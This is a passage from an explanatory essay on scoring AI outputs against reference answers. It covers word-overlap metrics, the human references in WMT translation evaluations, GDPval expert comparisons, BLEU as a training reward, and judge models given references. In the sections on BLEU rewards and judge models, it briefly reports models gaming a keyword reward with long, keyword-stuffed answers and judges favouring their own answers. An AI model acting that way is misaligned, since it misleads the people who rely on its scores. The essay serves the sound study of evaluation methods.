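A similarity score is highest when the output is identical to the reference answer, so any change to that answer, even an improvement, lowers the score. The reference answer about the backup has 20 words. Adding Answer A's sentence, "The last good copy is from Monday," makes the reference answer more useful but takes seven insertions, so the edit rate rises from 0 to 7/20, or 0.35. Deleting "not" from the original reference answer makes it false but raises the edit rate to only 1/20, or 0.05.

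Including the date can also lower Answer A's own score. Suppose the score is the share of an output's words that also appear in the reference answer, counting a repeated word at most as many times as the reference answer uses it. Answer A matches on three of its nine words without the date and four of sixteen with it, so adding the date lowers its score from 33% to 25%.

As a simple model, put quality on a single line, with the output at q and the reference answer at q_ref, and let the score be

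s = −|q − q_ref|

For systems below q_ref, improving also means getting closer to the reference answer, so even a mediocre reference answer ranks them correctly. Above q_ref, every improvement lowers the score, and a system two points better than the reference answer gets the same score as one two points worse. Real answers differ in many ways at once, so the turning point is less sharp, but scores still become unreliable first for the best systems, which are usually the ones an evaluator most wants to compare.

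### How often human references lose in translation

The best record comes from WMT, the translation competition, where annotators have rated the human reference alongside the machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects the ratings from 2022 to 2024. Annotators marked the errors in each segment, giving 5 penalty points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, and 25 for a passage that wasn't a translation at all, so a lower average is better. Two of the English–German campaigns included two human references.

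| Year | Languages | Rank of the human reference | Reference segments with a marked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30.3% and 35.6% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
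| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 | 41.9% and 47.6% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

A human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. Some of the 2024 margins were small. The Japanese–Chinese reference averaged 1.38 penalty points per segment against 1.25 for the winner, Claude 3.5. The gap was wider in English–Spanish, where the reference averaged 0.55 against 0.12 for GPT-4.

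The share of segments with an error is a poor guide to whether a reference is good enough. The 2022 English–Chinese reference had errors in 86.2% of its segments and still ranked first, while the 2024 English–Spanish reference had errors in only 18.6% and ranked eighth. Annotators also differ in how many errors they mark, and three annotators checked each English–Chinese segment, compared with one in the other campaigns. An evaluator therefore needs to compare the reference with the outputs rather than rely on the reference's error count alone.

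The claim in *REBEAL*'s subtitle, that human references are no longer the best translation, was true of the three pairs in 2024 but doesn't hold generally. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, analysed the human ratings from WMT's 2026 competition and found that human translation from scratch ranked first, whether ratings were averaged over segments or documents. Human post-edits came eighth on one average and second on the other. The human entries covered only six of the 16 language pairs, and annotators rated different systems on partly different texts, so the exact ranks are uncertain. Still, people came out ahead even after machine translation had two more years to improve. Much of the 2026 material was speech and social media posts, with video or screenshots for the annotators to consult, and harder material like this may favour a good human translator.

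How people rate a reference can also change the result. In WMT's 2019 competition, raters judged German-to-English translations against a human reference and found Facebook's system about as good as a second human translation. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) showed two professional translators and one non-translator all three versions of 317 of the sentences side by side, without presenting any version as the standard. Both professionals preferred the second human translation to the machine's and to the official reference (49% to 35% and 56% to 37% against the reference, with the rest ties). They had no significant preference between the reference and the machine translation.

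The second human translation was also the least like the reference, with a BLEU score of 21.9 compared with 35.9 for the machine translation. The original raters probably marked down the best of the three translations for differing from the reference, as a similarity score would have done. Toral's non-translator preferred the machine translation to both human ones by wide margins, so the ranking also depends on who does the rating. Three people are too few to show how translators and other readers differ in general.

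### Whether the scores give a bad reference away

An evaluator might hope that a bad reference answer would produce strange scores and so reveal itself. The main experiment in *REBEAL* bears on this. Kim and colleagues took post-edited German, Chinese and Korean references, damaged each in one of seven ways, and scored the same output against the clean version and the damaged one. Write M(h, r) for the score of output h against clean reference r, and r̃ for the damaged reference. Over all segments they computed two measures:

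violation rate = share of segments where M(h, r) < M(h, r̃)

robustness gap = average of M(h, r) − M(h, r̃)

The violation rate is how often the damage raises the score, and the robustness gap is how far the score falls on average. The table gives both for chrF, which runs from 0 to 100, and for MetricX, a trained scoring model with a 25-point scale.

| Damage to the reference | chrF violation rate | chrF gap | MetricX violation rate | MetricX gap |
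|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.00 | 19.7 | 0.01 | 8.10 |
| Fragments left in English | 0.01 | 25.5 | 0.01 | 9.56 |
| Translation into the wrong language | 0.00 | 40.0 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Neighbouring segment used instead | 0.00 | 26.9 | 0.04 | 7.11 |
| Neighbouring segment added | 0.00 | 13.0 | 0.00 | 7.23 |
| Meaning reversed | 0.06 | 5.3 | 0.04 | 1.16 |
| Names swapped | 0.98 | −43.3 | 0.23 | 1.18 |

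Kim and colleagues treat a low violation rate and a positive gap as signs of robustness. But the output is the same in both conditions, so a positive gap means the output lost points because of an error in the reference. If bad references couldn't affect the score, the gap would be zero.

The row for reversed meaning matters most for correctness. Reversing the reference's meaning lowered chrF by only 5.3 points, while typing errors in 30% of the reference lowered it by 13. MetricX shows the same pattern. A reference answer that wrongly reported a successful backup would seriously undermine the test, yet scores against it might look only slightly low. People saw the damage easily. In a check on 300 pairs per language, native speakers preferred the clean reference 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties.

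The 43-point rise in chrF after swapping names needs caution. Changing a name in the reference should normally remove matches with the output, so a rise that large means the altered references resembled the outputs far more than the clean ones did. The construction appendix doesn't explain the rise. Software picked out the names, and the language model GPT-5.5 received only that list and returned replacements, so it could not have rewritten anything else. Yet the appendix's German example is an entirely different sentence from the clean reference, with a stray surname at the front.

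The rise was also largest (49 points) where the fewest names changed and smallest (33 points) where the most changed. Someone may have swapped the names in a translation close to the outputs instead of in the clean reference, which would explain both facts, but this is a guess. The paper's claim that swapped names can reverse the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems depends on the same altered references. Neither the rise nor the 8 of 36 figure is safe to use until someone has checked the files.

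Kim and colleagues also tried references with natural errors. WMT's 2024 English–German data includes two human translations, so they scored one against the other on 288 segments where the scored translation had no marked error. The reference translation was clean in 73 of these segments and flawed in 215. chrF's correlation with human judgment was 0.14 where the reference was clean and −0.16 where it was flawed. MetricX's correlation barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.24.

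The correlations are hard to interpret, because a translation with no marked errors gets the same human score on every segment, and a correlation needs scores that vary. The averages are clearer but still ambiguous. The average chrF score fell from 59.9 to 52.2 when the reference was flawed, but CometKiwi, a scoring model that doesn't use a reference, also gave lower scores on those segments, so they may be harder to translate or to score. Kim and colleagues offer this test only as corroboration, since it covers one translation in one language pair.

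### Experts against models on office work

The largest blind comparison outside translation is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in which professionals from 44 occupations set tasks from their own work and produced the finished documents, spreadsheets or slides. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from the expert and a model, spending over an hour on each comparison on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of the time, so graders preferred the expert's work slightly more than half the time. OpenAI's 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* reports several models above 50%. The top model won or tied roughly 74% of the time, so graders preferred the expert's work to that model's in only about a quarter of comparisons.

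The comparisons may not have been fully blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and they warn that graders could have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. It is unclear whether graders did recognise any models, or whether doing so changed their verdicts.

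Layout clearly affected the verdicts. GPT-5 had the fewest problems following instructions and lost mainly on formatting, while Claude did especially well on appearance. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting it to check its layouts removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points, though the same prompt also told it to check for correctness and avoid wordiness. Some of this effect is legitimate, because a client would reject a report covered in black squares. But the win rate reflects the work as a whole, including presentation, so an evaluator can't use it to determine whether the expert's figures were right.

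Individual verdicts were also noisy. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. When more experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's work. So a reference answer that loses one comparison isn't necessarily worse than the answer it lost to.

### When a weaker reference is still good enough

A reference answer can be worse than an output overall and still be right on the point being scored. The reference answer about the backup includes a useless offer to run it again, but correctly states that the backup failed and why. If the score checks only those two facts, the offer doesn't affect the score.

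According to *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), machine translation systems have overtaken the human reference in accuracy, but the human translation is still clearly more fluent. When the paper balanced the two qualities, the reference and two leading systems were statistically tied. An evaluator could reasonably use that reference to judge fluency, but shouldn't use it to compare the accuracy of the best systems.

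A weaker reference can also rank systems well. Kanojia and colleagues built references for WMT's 2026 competition by selecting among machine translations, and entered them as a competitor. On 1,363 segments that people had also translated from scratch, raters gave the machine-made references 78.0 out of 100 and the human translation 83.7. Yet when chrF was used to rank 30 systems, the Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.83 using the machine-made references and 0.82 using the human translation. Scoring methods that use references were also still among the best performers in 2025, and the title of WMT's findings that year includes "References Still Help".

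I find this reply convincing when the goal is to separate systems of widely different quality or to check a specific fact that somebody has verified in the reference answer.

The reply is less convincing for ranking the top systems. GPT-5.5 wrote 23% of the machine-made references and got the highest chrF score against them, but human raters ranked it eighth. The reply also fails for any scoring rule that compares whole texts, because weaknesses elsewhere in the reference answer then affect the score.

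### Rating the references blind

The evaluator can do as WMT does and include each reference answer among the outputs being rated. Raters get the question, the facts and the unlabelled answers in random order, including answers from the strongest system being tested. They should know the subject, and they shouldn't have written any of the reference answers or know that one of the texts is the reference. The evaluator should remove names and put all the answers in the same file format, but keep the wording, since rewriting can change the content. Afterwards it's worth asking raters which texts they think a person wrote, as Toral did. If their preferences correlate with their guesses, beliefs about authorship may have influenced the ratings.

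People should do this rating, at least until a judge model has been shown to be reliable on the same kind of text. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge model that works without references. The model gave human post-edits the best average rank, 1.3, and ranked human translation from scratch in the middle, at 13.3, although WMT's human raters ranked translation from scratch first. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) repeated the GDPval comparison with a judge model, hiding who wrote each answer and balancing the order of the answers. Those are good precautions, but they don't show that the judge model prefers the answers an expert would.

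Several people should rate each reference answer. Suppose one answer in each pair is better and each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². GDPval's 71% agreement gives p ≈ 0.82, so a single rater would wrongly fail a better reference answer nearly one time in five. A majority vote of three raters would be right about 92% of the time. Real raters share some biases and sometimes see a tie, so the gain is probably smaller.

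The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as a reference answer losing. A reference answer competing with ten outputs of equal quality would come first only about one time in eleven, so failing to come first proves little. A better rule is that the reference loses to an output when most raters prefer that output on the quality the score measures. By that rule, the backup reference would roughly tie with Answer A on explaining what happened and why, but lose on help with recovering lost files.

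When a reference answer loses, the raters' reasons show what to fix. False statements need correcting, and missing facts need adding if the specification requires them. It's safer to give a writer the missing facts as notes than to paste in the winning output, which would give that output's system the same advantage that GPT-5.5 had. New raters should then judge the revised answer, because the old ones may recognise it.

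The share that lose belongs in the published results:

L = (reference answers that lost) / (reference answers rated)

If 50 of 200 randomly chosen reference answers lose, L is 25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 31%. A sample is enough to estimate L, but finding every bad reference answer means rating them all. The evaluator should report L from before any corrections, name the systems compared, and break L down by how each reference answer was made. Kanojia and colleagues' references averaged 75.8 out of 100 overall, but those taken from GPT-5.5 or Gemini were within about two points of the six strongest systems, while those taken from smaller open models were 14 to 17 points behind those systems.

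If L is high, the evaluator can still use the human answers by having raters judge whether the model's answer is better. In GDPval, a model's work wins if it is better than the expert's, even if the two look nothing alike. This removes the ceiling until a model wins nearly every time, but it requires far more rating work than an automatic score. Even a low L needs to be checked again when a stronger system arrives, since GDPval's best result rose from 47.6% in the 2025 paper to about 74% in the 2026 poster.

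## Scoring by textual similarity to the reference

After a reference answer does well in blind rating, evaluators still need a way to score outputs against it. The easiest method is to compute each output's textual similarity to the reference, because nobody has to read the texts. A program can score thousands of outputs in seconds, and repeating the calculation gives the same numbers.

### How the scores are calculated

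The simplest version counts shared words. Suppose the output has c words and the reference answer has r. For each different word, the program counts how often it occurs in each text and takes the smaller count. Adding these up gives the number of matches, k:

k = sum over all words w of min(count of w in output, count of w in reference)

Taking the smaller count, a step called clipping, stops an output from earning credit by repeating "the" fifty times. Precision is the share of the output's words that match, recall is the share of the reference's words that match, and F1 combines them:

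precision = k/c  recall = k/r  F1 = 2k/(c + r)

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced several measures of this type for summaries. ROUGE-N counts shared sequences of N words. In an example from Lin (2004), who developed the measures, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and ROUGE-N gives the same score to "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". ROUGE-L is instead based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. It scores the first sentence higher because three of its words match, compared with two in the second.

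BLEU uses clipped precision for sequences of one, two, three and four words (p₁ to p₄) and takes their geometric mean. Precision alone would favour very short outputs, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

When there are several reference answers, an output gets credit for each occurrence of a sequence, up to the highest number of times that sequence appears in any single reference.

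chrF compares sequences of characters, usually one to six long, and gives recall more weight than precision. "Night" and "night's" are different words to BLEU, but chrF gives credit for the letters they share.

The other two measures use embeddings. The usual way to compare two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

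BERTScore gives each word, or piece of a word, its own embedding, which depends on the surrounding sentence. It scores each word in the output by its cosine similarity to the closest match in the reference, and the average of these scores is the precision. Recall is the same average for the words in the reference, each matched to the closest word in the output, and F1 combines the two as before. A simpler method makes one embedding of each whole text and takes the cosine between them.

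### The backup answers, word by word

The calculation below uses a chattier version of the backup reference, with the same facts and 28 words:

> I checked the backup and it did not complete last night because the disk was full. Let me know if you would like me to run it again.

Answer B wrongly reports a successful backup. It is the reference answer with six words removed ("not" and "because the disk was full"), so all 22 of its words match. Answer A is correct, but five of its 16 words match ("the" twice, "disk", "backup" and "last"). These scores ignore capitals and punctuation.

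| Answer | Words | Matches | Word-overlap F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 16 | 5 | 10/44 = 0.23 | 0.14 | 0 |
| B (wrong) | 22 | 22 | 44/50 = 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Answer A shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so one term in BLEU's geometric mean is zero, which makes the score zero. Many programs add a small correction to avoid this, but the score stays very low.

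The closing offer accounts for 12 of Answer B's 22 matches, and "I checked" accounts for two more. Putting "not" back would make Answer B's report of the backup true, but it raises the F1 only from 0.88 to 0.90. Adding the closing offer to Answer A raises its F1 from 0.23 to 0.61, a gain nearly twenty times as large, although the offer contains no information about last night.

Removing the courtesies from every text still leaves the wrong answer ranked first. The reference becomes "The backup did not complete last night because the disk was full", and Answer B becomes "The backup did complete last night", which scores 0.67 against 0.36 for Answer A. Answer B scores higher because it phrases the facts as the reference does. It also scores higher, by 0.62 to 0.22, when both answers are compared with the shorter 20-word reference answer from earlier sections.

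### Whether embeddings solve the problem

Embeddings should raise Answer A's score, since "filled up" is close in meaning to "full" and "failed" is close to "did not complete". It's less clear that they would lower Answer B's score. Oliva and colleagues warn that sentences with opposite meanings, such as a sentence and its negation, may have similar embeddings.

BERTScore's averaging also favours Answer B. If we assume for simplicity that the words Answer B shares with the reference have the same embeddings in both texts, its precision is 1. Its recall is at least 22/28, because only six reference words lack an exact match and even those get some credit for their nearest neighbour. F1 is therefore at least 0.88, the same as for plain word overlap, and Answer A would have to beat that with only five exact matches. In practice, removing "not" changes the embeddings of the words around it, by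 an amount that depends on the model. An evaluator would have to run the chosen model on these texts to see whether Answer A overtakes Answer B, but Answer B would probably still score higher, by a smaller margin.

### When two systems change places

The simple model from the first section, where a and b are the weights on quality and style match, shows when this kind of error changes a ranking. Let system 1 be the better one, with average quality Q₁ > Q₂, and let system 2 match the reference's style more closely, with M₂ > M₁. System 2 comes out ahead, on average, when

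b(M₂ − M₁) > a(Q₁ − Q₂)

A worse system outranks a better one when its advantage in style match, multiplied by the style weight, exceeds its deficit in quality, multiplied by the quality weight. For example, let the quality weight be a = 0.3 and the style weight be b = 0.5. If system 1 has quality 0.8 and style match 0.3, it scores 0.39. If system 2 has quality 0.7 and style match 0.5, it scores 0.46 and wins despite being worse. If system 2's quality were only 0.3, it would score 0.34 and lose, so the risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when the systems are close in quality.

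If a similarity metric favours the worse system on average, a larger test set makes a wrong ranking more likely. Suppose the worse system scores 0.02 higher on average, and the gap on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.2. The worse system then comes out ahead about 69% of the time with 25 prompts and about 98% of the time with 400.

The model also has a more encouraging consequence. Good systems may tend to write like the reference answers, especially if strong writers or strong models produced them. If style match rises with quality, so that M = h × Q plus a constant, the expected gap becomes

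(a + b × h)(Q₁ − Q₂)

If h is above zero, the better system scores higher even when a is zero and the score measures only style. This works until someone trains a system to imitate the style without the quality, because the relationship between style and quality then no longer holds.

Real answers don't divide neatly into content and wording. The word "disk" is both, and a and b will differ from one prompt to the next. The model shows what has to be true for a ranking to go wrong, but not how often that happens.

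### Long answers to closed and open questions

Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected 5,236 paragraph-length answers from seven language models, and people rated 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. The questions came from WikiEval, which has factual questions with definite answers, based on Wikipedia pages; ASQA, which has ambiguous factual questions; and ANTIQUE, which has open questions asked on Yahoo! Answers.

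The table shows how well two similarity scores correlated with the human ratings. Each correlation is calculated from one model's answers, and the means are simple averages over the seven models.

| Question set | ROUGE-L, lowest to highest | ROUGE-L, mean | BERTScore, lowest to highest | BERTScore, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEval (closed) | 0.44 to 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.56 |
| ASQA (ambiguous) | −0.02 to 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.34 | 0.20 |
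| ANTIQUE (open) | −0.14 to 0.29 | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.26 | 0.02 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore were both useful on the closed questions but nearly useless on the open ones. BERTScore did no better overall, so using embeddings didn't help here. The individual correlations are rough, since WikiEval and ASQA had only about 50 rated answers per model. The paper's summary row shows even lower correlations for ANTIQUE (−0.08 and −0.24), though it evidently isn't a simple average of the seven.

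The raters saw the reference answer next to each output, which could have pulled their ratings towards the reference and made similarity scores look better than they are. That makes the poor result on open questions more striking. However, the quality of the references may partly explain it, because ANTIQUE's references are answers from Yahoo! Answers that experts had marked as relevant, and not all relevant answers there are good.

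On ASQA, exact match correlated better with the ratings than ROUGE-L did, though it is a much cruder measure. Exact match only checks whether the known short answers appear somewhere in the output, while ROUGE-L compares the whole text. The average correlation was 0.43 for exact match and 0.18 for ROUGE-L. This suggests that most of the words in a long reference answer add more noise than information about correctness.

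Xian and colleagues also looked at length and wording, and found that longer answers got lower ROUGE-L and BERTScore values. This is partly because every extra word that doesn't match the reference increases the denominator of F1. If Answer A gained ten words of sound advice on freeing disk space, none of them in the reference, its F1 would fall from 0.23 to 0.19.

The researchers measured wording by the average rarity of each answer's words. Human ratings on WikiEval and ANTIQUE showed no clear link with rarity, but ROUGE-L and BERTScore varied with it. This is some evidence of a style effect, but rarity is a crude measure of style, and many rare words are names and technical terms that carry the content. The researchers didn't reword answers and rescore them, so the study can't separate the effect of style from that of content.

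### BLEU as a reward

The best evidence for similarity scores comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The study began with 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Language models wrote the reference answers. With five references, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one users preferred 74.2% of the time. The rate was 76.7% for a reward model, a language model trained on human preferences to score answers, and 77.6% for a larger one (the paper's introduction gives 75.6%). Always choosing the longer answer matched users' preferences 65.1% of the time.

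The users voted without seeing the references, so their ratings were independent of them. Many prompts were open-ended. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The better answer got a BLEU score of 0.18 and the worse one 0.10, partly because the better one matched the reference's figure of 6.1 billion. In this case, the score reflected facts and instruction-following as well as phrasing.

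Chang and colleagues then used BLEU to train models. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. They trained on the 5,000 prompts, from a pool of 50,000, where the untrained model's BLEU score was lowest. People wrote about 45% of the pool's references, and language models wrote the rest. The table shows average results on four tests of instruction-following.

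| Model | Before training | Trained to imitate the references | Rewarded by a reward model | Rewarded by BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Using BLEU as the reward worked nearly as well as using the reward model for two of the three models. Random rewards raised the 7B model's average by only one point and lowered the 3B model's by more than four, so the gains weren't just a by-product of training. But training the models to imitate the references for the same number of steps worked about as well as BLEU for two models and clearly better for the third. The result is therefore at least as much evidence about the references as about BLEU.

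*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results with BLEU. On five tests, its 7B model averaged 31.6 with BLEU as the reward, 37.3 with a reward model and 36.3 with imitation. The researchers were comparing BLEU with their own method, and they trained on randomly chosen prompts. In a smaller trial by Chang and colleagues, the model scored 40.7 with random prompts and 45.3 with the hardest ones, so the choice of prompts probably explains some of the difference.

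Jiang and colleagues' own method rewards content and style separately. The content reward checks for keywords from the reference, in order, and the style reward checks features such as length and layout. A 3B model averaged 31.1 with both rewards, 28.3 without the style reward and 18.1 without the content reward. A measure that works well on ordinary outputs can still fail once a system is trained to maximise it. When the content reward counted keywords regardless of order, the average fell to 17.8 because the model learned to write long answers containing as many keywords as possible.

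### How both findings can be true

Chang and colleagues and Xian and colleagues gave similarity scores different jobs. On Chatbot Arena, BLEU compared two answers to the same question against the same references. Xian and colleagues' correlations compare one model's answers to different questions, each with its own reference. Some questions produce low similarity whatever the answer, perhaps because the reference is long or the subject allows many wordings. If dᵢ is the effect of question i, then

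scoreᵢ = a × qualityᵢ + b × style matchᵢ + dᵢ + errorᵢ

When two answers to the same question are compared, dᵢ cancels out. It also cancels during training, because each answer is compared only with seven others to the same prompt. Those eight answers come from one model, so they probably differ less in style than answers from two companies' systems would. A score can therefore be a decent training reward but a poor way to rank finished systems. In Amazon's Hindi study, for example, the model with the highest BLEU score was not the best.

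The quality of the references also matters. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time. With one from a very small model, agreement was 60.9%, worse than choosing the longer answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references, which were about 4.5 times as long as the answers, gave only 69.5% agreement. In a smaller training trial, a model rewarded for matching Gemini's references scored 34.6, almost exactly the same as before training.

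Averaging over many prompts also makes the score more reliable. A score that picks the better answer 74% of the time is unreliable for any single answer, but if its mistakes were independent, a majority over 25 prompts would be right more than 99% of the time. Training averages over thousands of prompts. This calculation doesn't hold if the mistakes come from style, because they would then all favour the same system. Chang and colleagues also removed ties from the Arena votes, which left the clearer comparisons.

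The last explanation is that training with BLEU may raise a model's grades by teaching it a style the judge favours, without improving its answers. GPT-4.1-mini graded all four tests, and it may favour the style of the references in the training pool, more than half of which came from language models, including ChatGPT. Chang and colleagues didn't test for this. They did have two people compare 120 pairs of answers, and these raters found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. But those figures include ties, and both raters were co-authors, although they hadn't seen any outputs beforehand.

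Shared style is unlikely to be the full explanation. People cast the Arena votes, and in a separate check of the models' claims against web searches, the BLEU-trained model did better than the model trained with a reward model on two sets of questions and equally well on a third. The BLEU-trained models also didn't simply copy the references' style. The 3B model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word that appeared in fewer than 1% of the references.

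### When to use a similarity score

The 2026 textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends BLEU only when there are several diverse references and good outputs don't vary much. That is a sensible default, though the Arena result suggests it's too strict for comparing two answers to the same prompt over a large set.

A similarity score is defensible for closed questions with short answers and for detecting a large drop in quality between two versions of the same system. Two versions usually have about the same style, so M₁ − M₂ is small. If the developer has changed the system's tone or typical length, that change alone may move the score. The evaluator should compare systems on the same prompts and report average output lengths next to the scores.

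Choosing the measure before seeing any results also helps. Oliva and colleagues describe one study of summaries in which ROUGE-1 was the weakest version of ROUGE and another, on different data, in which it was the best. An evaluator who tries every version can usually find one that favours the system they prefer.

A similarity score is not a defensible way to judge a single answer when a "not", a number or a name decides whether it's right. It's also a poor basis for ranking the best systems on open questions, particularly if one of them learned from the reference writers' texts or from outputs those writers had read. When a user asks whether last night's backup ran, the score should fail Answer B, but none of the word-based measures here does.

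## Scoring by a judge model that is shown the reference

A judge model can catch a missing "not" that word counts don't detect, because it responds to a sentence's meaning as well as its words. It can also respond to tone and layout. The prompt's instructions for using the reference answer partly determine which of these affect the verdict.

### What goes into the prompt

A typical prompt contains instructions, the user's question, the reference answer, the output to grade and a fixed format for the verdict. In single grading, the judge model gets one output and returns "correct" or "incorrect", or a mark from 1 to 5. In pairwise grading, it gets two outputs and picks the better one.

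Judge models sometimes favour an output because of its position in the prompt, so evaluators run each pair twice and reverse the order the second time. They can then count a pair as a tie if the two verdicts differ, or average the accuracy of the two runs. A judge that always picks the first output produces only ties under the first rule and scores 50% accuracy under the second.

The instructions about the reference vary much more. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tells the judge that the reference "is always correct" and asks it to find mistakes by comparison and judge only correctness. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tells the judge to use a human-written answer not only to check facts but also to decide whether an output's language is natural, which makes the writer's style part of the standard.

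Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare two of their own prompts in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. With RefEval, the judge must pick the output that better follows the user's instruction, given the reference as an example of success. With RefMatch, it must pick the output that is more similar to the reference.

An evaluator who uses a 1-to-5 scale also has to decide what mark to give the reference. If the prompt presents it as a 5, an answer better than the reference can't get a higher mark. If the prompt gives it no mark, the judge has to guess how far below the reference a 3 should be.

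### Finance questions with definite answers

The case for showing the judge a reference is strongest when questions have a right answer. For a paper revised in April 2026, Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions and answer them from scratch. Each question-answer pair took about an hour to write, tidy and check.

The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test of conversation. GPT-4 had written the reference answers, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error. The researchers corrected all 15 by hand, but anyone who had used the originals with this kind of prompt would have told the judge that these flawed answers were always correct.

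Six language models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response, and they failed it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the markers reached no clear verdict, then measured how well judge models agreed with the rest using Cohen's kappa (κ). Kappa corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

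κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If a judge and the experts each passed half the responses, pₑ would be 0.5, and agreement on 85% of responses would give a κ of 0.70.

The table shows agreement across five judge models. It covers only the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, so that the researchers could include GPT-4o's correct answers as references.

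| Reference shown to the judge | κ |
|---|---|
| Written or corrected by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human reference edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A reference helps most when the judge can't answer the question itself. In pairwise grading with no reference, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (κ) was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on those it had got wrong. A human reference raised these to 0.92 and 0.83. Giving GPT-4o its own wrong answers as references instead lowered the 0.30 to 0.16. With human references, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the experts more than GPT-4o did without references (0.63 against 0.47 in single grading).

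Similarity scores did much worse on the same pairs. BLEU had a κ of 0.15 and the best of five embedding models had 0.35, although both used the human references. The weakest judge model with a human reference had a higher κ than any of them.

The size of the gain calls for some caution because the human marks weren't independent of the reference. The markers saw the reference, and their guidelines required them to treat it as correct even if they found an error. The experts who marked the finance responses also came from the team that had written the references. A judge model shown the same reference would therefore tend to agree with the markers even where the reference was wrong.

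Errors can remain in a reference answer even after an hour of expert work. One finance question gives an appraised value of $550,750,000, but its reference answer uses $550,744,248.99. The error doesn't change the rounded result. If it had, the markers and the judge could both have made the same mistake, and their shared mistake would have counted as agreement in κ.

### What the wrong references show

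To make the wrong references, people edited the human-written ones to change the final answer while keeping the style roughly the same. With these references, κ fell from 0.69 to 0.21, well below the 0.46 for no reference. The content of the reference clearly has a large effect on these judges' scores. If they mainly rewarded resemblance to the experts' style, κ should have stayed close to 0.69.

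Both versions had the same style, so comparing them can't measure the effect of style. It is more relevant to compare the human references with GPT-4o's checked answers, since all are correct but they come from different writers. The human references scored 0.69 (±0.06) and GPT-4o's answers scored 0.61 (±0.07). The gap could be due to chance, style or the markers having seen the human versions. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it, which seems right for questions like these.

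They also conclude that people can check model-written references instead of writing their own, which would save much of the hour spent on each question. But they warn that judges were already more likely to pass a wrong response if they had written it, and that using the judges' own answers as references made this worse.

A judge that followed a wrong reference faithfully would fail nearly every response, and a judge that gives every response the same verdict has a κ of exactly 0. The κ of 0.21 is therefore not a measure of how badly the judges did their job, because part of the remaining agreement comes from judges that passed a correct response when the reference should have led them to fail it. Most of these verdicts were plain errors, such as claiming that the response and the reference agreed. In a few cases, GPT-4o pointed out that the reference was wrong and overruled it, once after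 an editor had swapped the definitions of two kinds of retirement product.

This sensitivity to content is an advantage over similarity scores, which may barely change when a reference's meaning is reversed, as Kim and colleagues found. It also means that a false reference distorts a judge model's scores more than it distorts similarity scores.

### Results by type of task

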